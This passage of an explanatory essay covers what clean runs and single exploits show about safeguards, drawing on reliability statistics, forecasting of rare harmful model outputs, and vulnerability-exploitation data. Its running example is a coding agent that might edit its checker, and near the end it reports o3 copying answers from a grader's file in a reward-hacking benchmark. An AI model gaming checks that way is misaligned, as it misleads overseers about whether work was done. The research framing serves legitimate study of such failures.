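Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 days of testing would be enough. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. A file-permission check that runs once per job might be closer to the exception.

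Cheap computing has since widened the range of failure rates that testing can establish. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but that other doubts then take over, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. More runs would not fix the blind spots in the company's monitor either. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though people often credit them with one. What it can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

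### What other evidence can add

If testing falls short, the rest of the confidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a simple design or a formal proof. In Bayesian terms, this evidence enters through the prior, which has to be strong. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts. A developer's past successes justify that belief only slowly. If the assessor starts from ignorance, ten successful projects out of ten give the next one an 11/12 chance of success.

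Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) opened a line of work, now called conservative Bayesian inference, that requires only a partial one. The assessor states only what her evidence supports, for example that she is 90% sure the failure rate is at most one in ten thousand, without specifying how her belief is distributed below or above that rate. The method then calculates the worst answer that any prior consistent with her statement would give.

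Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for the probability that the next m uses will all be clean. Take the assessor above, with 1,000 clean runs behind her and 1,000 runs to come. The worst prior puts her 90% exactly at one in ten thousand, the highest rate her statement allows. Where the other 10% does most damage is less obvious. A very high failure rate would almost certainly have shown itself in the first 1,000 runs, and a rate barely above one in ten thousand hardly threatens the next 1,000. So the worst prior puts the whole 10% at some rate x in between, chosen to make this fraction as small as possible:

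[0.9 × 0.9999^2000 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^2000] ÷ [0.9 × 0.9999^1000 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^1000].

The fraction is lowest, at 88%, when the failure rate x is about 0.08%. A safeguard with that failure rate has a 44% chance of getting through the first 1,000 runs without failing and a 56% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000.

Without any tests, the same assessor's worst case would have been 81%, so the clean runs added seven points. The observer who began with no idea of the failure rate would say 50% after the same runs. Most of the 88% therefore comes from the assessor's initial statement, and the calculation doesn't correct that statement if it is wrong. Salako and Muhammad also stress that whether a prior is cautious depends on what is being estimated. The worst prior for predicting future clean runs differs from the worst prior for bounding the failure rate, so an assessor can't assume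 that one pessimistic prior is pessimistic for every purpose.

### When runs are not independent

Every figure so far depends on the runs being independent, which is often the weakest assumption in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why failures cluster. The inputs that make a program fail tend to lie close together, and a system whose inputs change gradually can move into such a region and stay there. One failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

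They use a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. It has two parameters, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. Independence is the special case λ = x. Suppose that x is 1% and λ is 99%, so that failures come in bursts of about a hundred. After a clean run, a new burst begins with probability

x(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − x) ≈ 0.0001.

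A series of 1,000 runs would then have no failures about 90% of the time, compared with about 0.004% if the runs were independent and had the same 1% failure rate. After a clean series, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate, and the company would have had no warning that the bound was too low.

For an AI agent, the likelier problem is that many runs share a task. Suppose the company's 1,000 runs are 50 repetitions of each of 20 tasks. If the agent either always or never edits the checker on a given task, the company has only 20 independent observations, and the 95% upper bound is about 14%. If repetitions of the same task are as independent as runs on different tasks, the bound is 0.3%. The right bound is presumably somewhere between the two, but the company can't tell where from a perfect record, because it has no failures to check for clustering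 by task.

Salako and Zhao also prove that an unbroken series of clean runs can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. Suppose, for example, that an assessor is 90% sure that a safeguard fails independently once in 10,000 runs. She gives the other 10% to an extreme form of clustering, with a 1% chance that every run in the series fails and a 99% chance that none does. Her confidence in the good safeguard drops to 77% after 10,000 clean runs and to 31% after 30,000. The good safeguard would probably have failed by then, while the clustered one still has a 99% chance of a perfect record, however long the series. Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile unless the assessor is confident enough beforehand. In some of their scenarios, a few failures leave her more confident than none would, presumably because scattered failures are evidence against clustering.

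In some of their scenarios, the independence assumption still gives cautious answers. But Salako and Muhammad, summarising this work, note that even small departures from independence can matter a lot. A report of 1,000 clean runs should therefore state how many different tasks, prompts and starting conditions those runs included.

### Forecasting from the near misses

Counting clean runs discards information about how close each one came to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, recover some of it. A language model normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Queries with elicitation probabilities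 of one in a million and one in a thousand will both very likely give a clean run, but the second is a thousand times as likely to produce a failure.

The worst query in a large deployment will probably be worse than any query in a small test. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide class of distributions, the largest values follow a shape known as the Gumbel distribution. In its tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ rises:

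log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the share that matters in deployment, such as one in 90,000, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose a test has 900 queries. The tenth-highest score then represents about one query in 90, and the highest about one in 900. Suppose also that these two queries have elicitation probabilities of 10^−6 and 10^−4, and that the fitted line passes through both points. Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds, so its size falls from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 9,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 90,000, even if all 900 test queries produced clean answers.

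Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects, then computed how likely Anthropic models from 2024 were to answer each query with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close.

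They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, and the Gumbel method did so in 34%. Underestimating is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release a model, so this difference matters more than average accuracy. However, the Gumbel method's bad forecasts can be far off. Its average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, so if 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three on average.

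One of their experiments is especially close to the problem of clean runs. They forecast how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability when fewer than one in m did, where m is the number of queries in the test, so most tests contained no such query. The Gumbel forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. The log-normal forecasts were off by a factor of 2,000 or more, so the bulk of the queries is evidently a poor guide to the worst ones.

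Small risks add up over many queries, even if no single query is likely to elicit a harmful answer. If each of 90,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 59%.

The method relies on substantial assumptions to extrapolate this far. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. A fit to ten points is noisy, and the case for the Gumbel shape rests partly on an analogy with how language models improve in training. The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues could check covered about a thousandfold increase in queries, far short of the billions of queries a popular model answers. The method also computes the probability of one fixed sentence, so it misses every other way to word the same harmful answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers instead. In the cases where the worst query's elicitation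 probability exceeded one half, the forecasts correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

### Estimating the risk of a single query

Harmful answers are rare, so finding them by sampling whole answers takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get round the models' refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, the model complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

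Their remedy is importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activations so that it refuses less, and draw answers from the copy. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how much likelier it was under the original model than under the copy:

estimated risk = average of [P(answer | original) ÷ P(answer | copy)] × [1 if harmful, otherwise 0].

If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 1% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each appearance of that answer in the copy's samples counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues can estimate risks of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples from the original model would all be clean 95% of the time, and the rule of three would then give only an upper bound of 0.6%.

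Clean runs on one wording of a request are weak evidence about other wordings. Because estimating the risk of each query took little compute, the researchers could measure how much wording matters. They had another language model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most dangerous rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk from about one in ten million to 28%.

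Angell and colleagues then tested whether the estimates hold for unseen queries. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, used 30% to estimate how risk varies across queries, and predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. If a share F of queries has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries reaches that threshold is 1 − F^n. With F at 99.9% and n at 1,000, the chance is 63%. They report that the predictions were reliable at different thresholds.

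The test was probably easier than "unseen" suggests. If the split separated individual rewordings, as Angell and colleagues' description implies, then nearly every one of the 309 requests had rewordings in both parts. In that case the method was tested on new wordings of familiar requests, and it might do less well on new requests. It also requires access to the model's weights and an automatic judge of harm, which can err. They tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before they answer, whereas a coding agent that edits a checker takes many steps in an environment that responds to it. They sketch an extension to conversations of several turns but leave it for later work.

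Both forecasting methods choose queries without using the model's earlier answers. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse experiments to attackers who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. An attacker who tries 25 rewordings, keeps the most successful and rewords it again soon has queries that a random sample would almost never contain. If F describes the random sample, 1 − F^n is a poor estimate of such an attacker's chance of success, however large n is.

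## How security engineering weighs one exploit and counts exploited flaws

In computer security, attackers normally adapt to what has worked before, and engineers often act on a single exploit no matter how many clean runs they have seen. This attitude comes partly from programming, where people learned to distrust clean runs even when nobody was attacking.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, described a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, about 18,000 trillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody could say in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can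 be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* objects that "never" is too strong for functions with only a few inputs, and the same is true of the four-digit lock. Dijkstra was writing about much larger mechanisms, and about testing them as black boxes, by comparing inputs with outputs without looking inside. He advised looking inside, and writing programs whose structure lets people show by reasoning that they are correct.

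*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives an example of what black-box testing can miss. Researchers had fuzzed Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions, for years, feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to look for failures. A person reading the code then found a one-line division by zero that an attacker could have used to disrupt the service. The fuzzers had produced far more clean runs than any company will get from its coding agent, and apparently none of them reached that line with a divisor of zero.

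Dijkstra also explained why the prior probability that a large program is flawless should be low. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. If a program has a thousand components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, the whole program is only about 37% likely to be correct. Böhme goes further and holds that one must assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws.

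Anyone who accepts this assumption has already given up the universal claim, so they learn little about it from one more exploit. Herley and van Oorschot similarly find published attacks interesting when people believed the system was secure, and less so when people already thought it was insecure. An exploit in an ordinary web browser still matters, mainly because it identifies a particular flaw and a way to use it.

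### When one exploit is enough

Suppose that Dijkstra's multiplier gets exactly one of its 2^54 products wrong. If it multiplies random pairs for ten years, at 20 microseconds each, it has less than one chance in a thousand of trying the pair it gets wrong. For most purposes, that is a very reliable multiplier. But if the wrong product opens a bank vault and a thief knows the pair, he needs only one multiplication. The failure rate on random inputs has almost no bearing on the vault's security, because the thief chooses the input.

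Exploits also matter more when people can copy them. An exploit for a program is usually a program or a piece of text, so using it again takes almost no effort, and it works on every machine that runs the same vulnerable version in the same way. Böhme reports that Manfred Paul demonstrated working exploits for Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024. About 3.5 billion people use Chrome alone. Most of them presumably browsed without trouble the day before the contest, but their clean sessions did not protect them from anyone else who had found the same flaws.

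The damage from one successful attack also matters. If a thief copies a customer database, a million legitimate log-ins afterwards do not make the data private again.

Spam filtering meets only some of these conditions. Spammers choose what they send, and they can copy a message that gets through as often as they like. But one unwanted message wastes only a few seconds of its reader's time, so it makes sense to judge a filter by the share of spam it stops. If spammers find a wording that always gets through, that share falls, and people notice. If the hazard is bad weather or careless typing, nobody is steering the system towards its worst input, so the failure rate over ordinary use is again a reasonable guide.

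One exploit is therefore enough to show that a safeguard is inadequate when someone can cause the failure on purpose and one success, or copies of it, would do unacceptable harm. Disclosure matters because knowledge of the exploit has to reach someone who wants to use it.

### How disclosure changes the rate

Security engineers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before its developers know about it, and an n-day once it is public. A flaw can have an exploit rate of zero for years because nobody knows about it. Publishing the flaw doesn't change the product, but it changes what users and attackers know.

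BeyondTrust sells software for controlling computers remotely, and in 2026 an AI research agent called Hacktron found a way to run commands on it without logging in. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw one group of attackers use the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. If the company's records had shown a million clean sessions before the disclosure, the rule of three would have put the exploit rate below three in a million. That estimate would have been correct for sessions with people who didn't know about the flaw, but within a week it would have been useless as a forecast.

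Attacks on a flaw can begin before it is published or years afterward. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which the company, which sells data on exploits, recorded exploitation in the first half of the year. In 116 cases, the evidence of attacks dated from the day of publication or earlier, so publication can hardly have caused them. In another 75, the attacks began within 31 days of publication. But for 148 flaws, or 30%, more than a year passed between publication and the first evidence of exploitation, and for 55 of those it was more than four years. A year without evidence of attacks therefore doesn't show that attackers will never exploit a flaw.

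Attackers also keep exploiting old flaws. In Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier.

### Why defences accumulate

Herley applies the same asymmetry as Dijkstra to defences. One example is the set of passwords that nobody will ever guess. Herley calls this set untestable because a successful guess shows that a password is outside it, but no length of time without one can show that a password is inside it.

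Suppose an expert claims that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. Refuting this would require a shorter password that is known to be secure, but nobody can establish that a password is secure. So observation can never refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The expert can reply that the account is insecure and that Herley has been lucky.

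By contrast, one successful attack on a system that has a measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient. Herley points out how easily people shift from calling a measure "sufficient" to calling it "necessary". Evidence that supports the first claim also supports the second, but an attack can refute only the first.

As a result, a new attack, or even an imagined one, can justify adding a defence, but "no possible observation argues one out". Defences that are each sensible alone may be impossible to follow together. One common rule is to choose a different password for every account. Herley cites a calculation that following it for 100 accounts, with passwords of 40 random bits each, means remembering 4,525 random bits, about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 digits of π. Unrefutable claims also don't show which defences matter most. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts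 who differed greatly on how important the usual recommendations were.

Claiming that a defence is an improvement, rather than necessary, doesn't make the claim much easier to test. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats have the same experience as passengers on a ship without them unless the ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't show that lifeboats are useless. A worthless defence can also have a clean record when attacks are rare. If one user in a million falls victim each year with such a defence, there is a 5% chance of seeing no victims in three million user-years.

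### What can happen and what will

Some people avoid the problem by defining insecurity by what can happen instead of what will happen. Herley quotes a definition under which a secure system must defend against all possible attacks, including those unknown to the defender. A system that meets this definition is safe from harm because no attack on it can succeed, but many systems that don't meet it never come to harm either. The definition is also no easier to test, because nobody can observe that something is impossible.

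Showing that attackers can do something doesn't show that they will, unless we also assume that attackers do whatever they can. Herley finds this assumption stated outright in a popular textbook. The usual justification is that many computer attacks, unlike burglary, cost almost nothing. That is an empirical claim, which may hold for some attacks and fail for others. Without the assumption, "if you don't do this, something bad can happen" means only that whatever the defence doesn't rule out remains possible, which is true of every defence anybody might propose.

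Herley's remedy is to write the claim so that it could fail. It should take the form "if a specific condition holds and you don't take the measure, a specific outcome will follow." "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because one can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. The engineer who wants the checker write-protected could say, "If agents can edit the checker and half the tasks are impossible to do honestly, agents will edit it in at least five of the next 1,000 runs." A thousand runs with no edits would refute her claim, provided that the company looked for edits properly.

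Researchers have tested some old advice in this way, and some of it failed. Herley and van Oorschot trace the rule that passwords should mix letters, digits and symbols to a concern from around 1979 about users who chose English words. Supporters assumed the rule would push people towards random-looking strings, but hardly anyone checked for about three decades. When researchers did, they found that it didn't have that effect. Other researchers found that when organisations force people to change their passwords, many of the new passwords are easy to guess from the old ones. Both rules had an intended effect that researchers could measure, and its absence was evidence against the rule.

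The retailer's fifteen quiet years, like other clean runs, are some evidence, even though they refute nothing. Herley himself says that probabilistic methods are very useful in practice once one assumes realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and costs. A company that records outcomes can therefore drop a defence because it appears to prevent too little harm, without proving it unnecessary.

### Proofs and the assumptions behind them

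A formal proof seems to cover every case at once, which testing can't do. One of the best known is the proof for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Böhme counts 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Among other things, researchers proved that seL4 keeps information confidential according to a stated policy. Four years later, other researchers published Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in timing. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early, and the time this takes can depend on a secret.

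The proof was correct, but it was about a model of the program that left out timing of this kind. Böhme describes a more systematic demonstration by Bognar and colleagues, who studied two security architectures for small embedded devices, both with formal proofs. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, such as that protected software can't access unprotected memory, and showed how an attacker could exploit the failure of each one.

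A successful attack on a system proven secure therefore shows that either an assumption of the proof is false or the machine doesn't satisfy the assumptions, but not which, much as Duhem would have expected. Herley adds that if a proof assumes attackers cannot do something, such as factor very large numbers quickly, one successful attack can expose the mistake. If it assumes they can do something, such as obtain the file of scrambled passwords, no observation will ever show that the assumption is too pessimistic. The ratchet therefore applies to proofs too, because overly optimistic assumptions get corrected while overly pessimistic ones tend to stay.

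Proofs are still useful. Herley and van Oorschot say that a formal guarantee concentrates doubt on its assumptions. After a proof, an engineer can try to break each assumption on a short list instead of worrying about every line of the program.

Böhme turns this into a method, modelled on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics. Lakatos held that counterexamples improve theorems by forcing mathematicians to sharpen vague definitions. In Böhme's version, engineers prove a program secure, then attack the real system. If the attack succeeds, they find out which assumption, property or tool let it through, correct it, and prove the program secure again. After Spectre, for instance, the seL4 team would have to add the requirement that running time must not depend on secrets. But processors can leak secrets through timing in many ways, and a definition that rules out Spectre may leave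 others open.

An exploit has a practical advantage over a clean run because it shows engineers what to repair. Apple's iPhone gives some idea of what such repairs can achieve. For several years, according to Böhme, hackers needed at most a few weeks after each release to produce a jailbreak, which removes the restrictions Apple places on the phone. By 2022, the phones could still be broken into, but it was much harder. A flaw that would once have been enough for a jailbreak was only the starting point for eight more months of work.

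The method works only if somebody wants to attack the system. Böhme calls security "a function of incentive", since a system that nobody bothers to attack will look secure whether or not it is. A large bounty that nobody claims is better evidence of security than silence with no bounty. Its likelihood ratio is stronger because the money attracts searchers who would probably have found an existing flaw. Exploit prices can also be a rough measure of security. A study of the market from 2016 to 2021 found brokers offering $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete set of exploits that takes over an Android phone or iPhone and survives a restart.

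### Choosing which flaws to fix

An organisation that treated every known flaw as decisive would never finish patching. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists publicly known flaws by number. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 4,275 new entries in January 2026 and 17,004 in October. Security teams therefore also ask how often attackers use such flaws.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published flaw a probability that somebody will exploit it. The older approach is to prioritize flaws by severity, or how much harm an exploit could do. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* claims that a team which fixes everything with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10 has to fix over half of all published flaws, though attackers will use only a few of them. Version 5 of EPSS, from June 2026, scores more than 318,000 flaws. On a measure where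 a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025, version 5 reached 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4. These figures come from Empirical Security, which helped to create EPSS and sells services built on it.

Using a forecast like this to choose which flaws to patch makes the list much shorter but still misses some that attackers exploit. Cyentia calculated that fixing every flaw with a score of at least 0.1 under version 3 would have covered 80% of exploited flaws, and that half of the flaws fixed would have been exploited ones.

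The other approach is to wait for evidence of an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch the flaws in it by set deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In June 2026, CISA (2026) directed agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer lower-risk ones. The decision depends on four factors, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*: whether the affected system faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and whether it gives them partial or total control.

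A flaw's presence in CISA's catalogue is strong evidence that attackers have exploited it, but its absence is only weak evidence that they haven't. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on its own list. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue.

Estimates of the share of published flaws that anyone has exploited differ by a factor of more than twenty. Google's researchers put it at 0.23% for flaws disclosed in 2026. Bettini (2026) reports that VulnCheck confirmed exploitation for 1% of the flaws of 2025. Empirical Security's *Latest version of the industry’s leading exploitation prediction model* (2026) gives about 2.5%, while Cyentia found exploitation activity for about 6% of all published flaws. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, gives 5% to 7%.

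Some of this spread is expected, since older flaws have had longer to attract attackers than flaws published this year. Observers also use different sensors and may count different things, from attempts against a sensor to confirmed break-ins. Even by the highest of these estimates, more than nine flaws in ten have no known exploitation. Some of them have none because users installed the patch in time, and others because nobody was watching when the attack came, so the estimates do not measure how hard the flaws are to exploit.

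### The cost of an attack

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, offer an economic explanation for why so much possible harm never happens. An attacker who targets the whole internet has to profit across everyone he attacks, so having some easy victims isn't enough. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts it opens are worth.

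Suppose it costs one dollar to find each dog's name, one name in 10,000 opens an account, and each opened account yields 1,000 dollars. Finding a million names would cost a million dollars and open 100 accounts, which would yield only 100,000 dollars, so the attack isn't worth carrying out. If a program could find the names for five cents each, the same attack would earn a profit of 50,000 dollars, with no change in anybody's password. A low exploit rate can therefore depend on the price of an attack, and anyone who relies on the rate should know what would change that price. The cost of finding a million names also does little to protect a person who is targeted individually, since an attacker who has picked one rich victim will pay to learn one dog's name.

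Safe makers have long included the effort needed for a break-in in their security claims. In the United States, a safe rated TL-15 or TL-30 has to keep out professional testers using specified tools for 15 or 30 minutes of working time. Buyers know that such a safe can be opened, and the rating means only that it resists those tools for that long. The rating is refuted if testers get in after ten minutes with the permitted tools, but not if a burglar gets in after two hours. A buyer can compare the rated time with how long the police need to answer the alarm.

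Rating safes in minutes makes sense because a burglar who has learned from drilling one safe still has to drill the next. With software, most of the effort often goes into the first exploit, and repeating it can take almost no effort. The closest equivalent to a safe's rating is the millions of dollars that brokers pay for a phone exploit, but the buyer pays once and can then use the exploit on many phones until somebody fixes the flaw.

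### Whether AI-assisted discovery has changed the figures

If AI systems make it easier to find flaws and write exploits, attackers might exploit a larger share of flaws, or the first attack might come sooner. The number of published flaws did rise in 2026. Epoch AI observes that a large jump coincided with the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company said could find flaws without human help.

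The number of exploited flaws also rose, but usually more slowly than the number published. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 10% more newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list than in the previous six months, while published flaws grew by 45%. Researchers at Cisco Talos found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year and additions to CISA's catalogue 37%, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited. Google's count of exploited flaws grew fastest, from about 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026).

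| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 (2025) | 18 (January–August) | ITPro |
| Zero-days exploited per month | 8 (2025) | 11 (January–August) | ITPro |
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of newly published ones | 2.7% (second half of 2023) | 1.4% (first half) | Garrity |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half) | Garrity |
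| Share exploited on or before the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half) | Garrity |

Garrity's growth figures imply that the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws was still about 1.85% in the second half of 2025, so it dropped by about a quarter in six months. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, which equal 0.27% and 0.25% of Epoch AI's counts of published flaws. This small difference means little because Google and Epoch AI count publications somewhat differently. Neither calculation shows a rise in the share of flaws that are exploited.

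The share for 2026 will probably increase as the year's flaws age. Nearly a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack, and flaws published in 2026 have not had that long. Garrity says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can also fall while defenders face more exploited flaws. If the number of published flaws doubles and the number exploited grows by 37%, the share falls by about a third. The share is useful for deciding which flaws to fix first, but the number of exploited flaws and the damage they do are more relevant to judging whether the internet has become more dangerous.

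The evidence that attackers are getting faster is mixed. The median time to known exploitation fell by a third, but about 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, hardly more than 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The shorter median therefore seems to come from flaws exploited after the first month. Some of the drop might have happened even if attackers worked no faster, because a surge in publication gives them more young flaws to choose from. The share exploited by the day of publication was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the 2026 figure is a return to the earlier level.

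Flaws found by AI systems don't yet seem to attract attackers more than other flaws do. Garrity collected 1,061 flaws whose finders said they had used AI to help discover them. Of these, 14 were confirmed to have been exploited, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.7% and 2.2%. The comparison also can't separate how attractive the flaws are from how their finders handle them. Defenders who find a flaw with an AI system can often arrange a patch before they disclose the flaw, which would lower the exploit rate even if the flaw were unusually attractive to attackers.

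Google's researchers give some reason to think it might be. Half of the flaws they identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws, Help Net Security reports. They suggest this is largely because researchers often point their AI agents at sensitive infrastructure. They also warn that public records miss many AI discoveries, since there is no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws without publishing anything.

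Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The evidence for discovery is strong. For exploitation, the researchers attribute most of the growth to n-days and say only that attackers may be using AI tools to turn patches and announcements into exploits more quickly. Garrity thinks people have overhyped AI-assisted discovery relative to the evidence so far. The two views are closer than they sound, since attackers are exploiting more flaws and nobody has yet measured how much of the increase is due to AI.

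### When a 1% chance justifies a repair

An organisation doesn't need to believe that an attack is likely before it fixes a flaw. Suppose that a flaw has a 1% chance of leading to a breach within a year, that the breach would cost 2 million dollars, and that a repair costs 5,000 dollars and removes nine-tenths of the risk. The numbers are invented. The expected loss without the repair is

0.01 × 2,000,000 = 20,000 dollars.

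The repair costs 5,000 dollars and lowers the expected loss by 18,000 dollars, to 2,000. The company is right to pay for it even if it's 99% sure that nothing will happen this year.

The repair is worth its price whenever 0.9 × p × 2,000,000 is more than 5,000, so the chance of a breach, p, must be above about 0.28%. Because of this threshold, how much evidence changes the company's estimate can differ from how much it matters to the decision. Suppose that somebody demonstrates an exploit and the estimate rises from 1% to 60%. The company was going to make the repair anyway, so the exploit is mainly a reason to make it sooner. Now suppose that the estimate starts at 0.4%, and that a searcher runs fourteen tests, each with a 5% chance of finding the suspected flaw if it exists, and finds nothing. These results halve the odds that the flaw exists. If the chance of a breach falls in proportion,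 it drops to about 0.2%, and the repair is no longer worth its price.

The company can also use the counts of exploited flaws to judge whether a flaw passes the same threshold. If it knows only that the flaw was published in 2026, Google's figure gives a 0.23% chance that attackers have used it anywhere. The chance that they will use it against this company is lower still, so at these prices the repair can wait. If the flaw then appears in the KEV catalogue, somebody has certainly used it. But Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than a tenth of organisations, so the company should also consider whether the affected system faces the internet and whether attackers can automate the exploit. Three of CISA's four factors mainly concern the chance of an attack, while the fourth, how much control the attacker gains, mainly concerns the size of the loss.

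Herley and van Oorschot criticise security advice that implicitly aims to minimise risk alone, because anyone with that aim should never neglect a defence. They propose minimising the sum of the risk and the cost of defending against it. But a company may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a breach that would bankrupt it, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

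The coding agent's checker is clearly worth fixing, because write-protecting one file takes a few minutes and a false pass that reaches the payment system could cost far more than the fix. The manager may be right that fewer than one run in a hundred will defeat the checker, and the engineer can get it fixed without changing his mind.

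## Experiments in which AI systems left known loopholes unused

If the company write-protects its checker, it will never learn why the agent left the file alone in the other 999 runs. The reason still matters for the next safeguard, since an agent that overlooked one loophole may notice another. Researchers can study the reasons by building tests around loopholes they know are open. Since the loophole is there, a clean run in such a test means that the agent missed it, left it alone, or used it without anybody noticing.

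### Jobs that an agent can do honestly

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives agents jobs that they can do properly or by taking shortcuts. The agents clean data and train a small model on it, search server logs for the cause of a fault, speed up a program, or rebuild a dataset from fragments. Each job has six steps. In one step, the agent must find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead listed the folder, found a file in which the grader kept the correct identifiers, and copied them out with two commands. When Thaman hid that file, the same agent searched the log.

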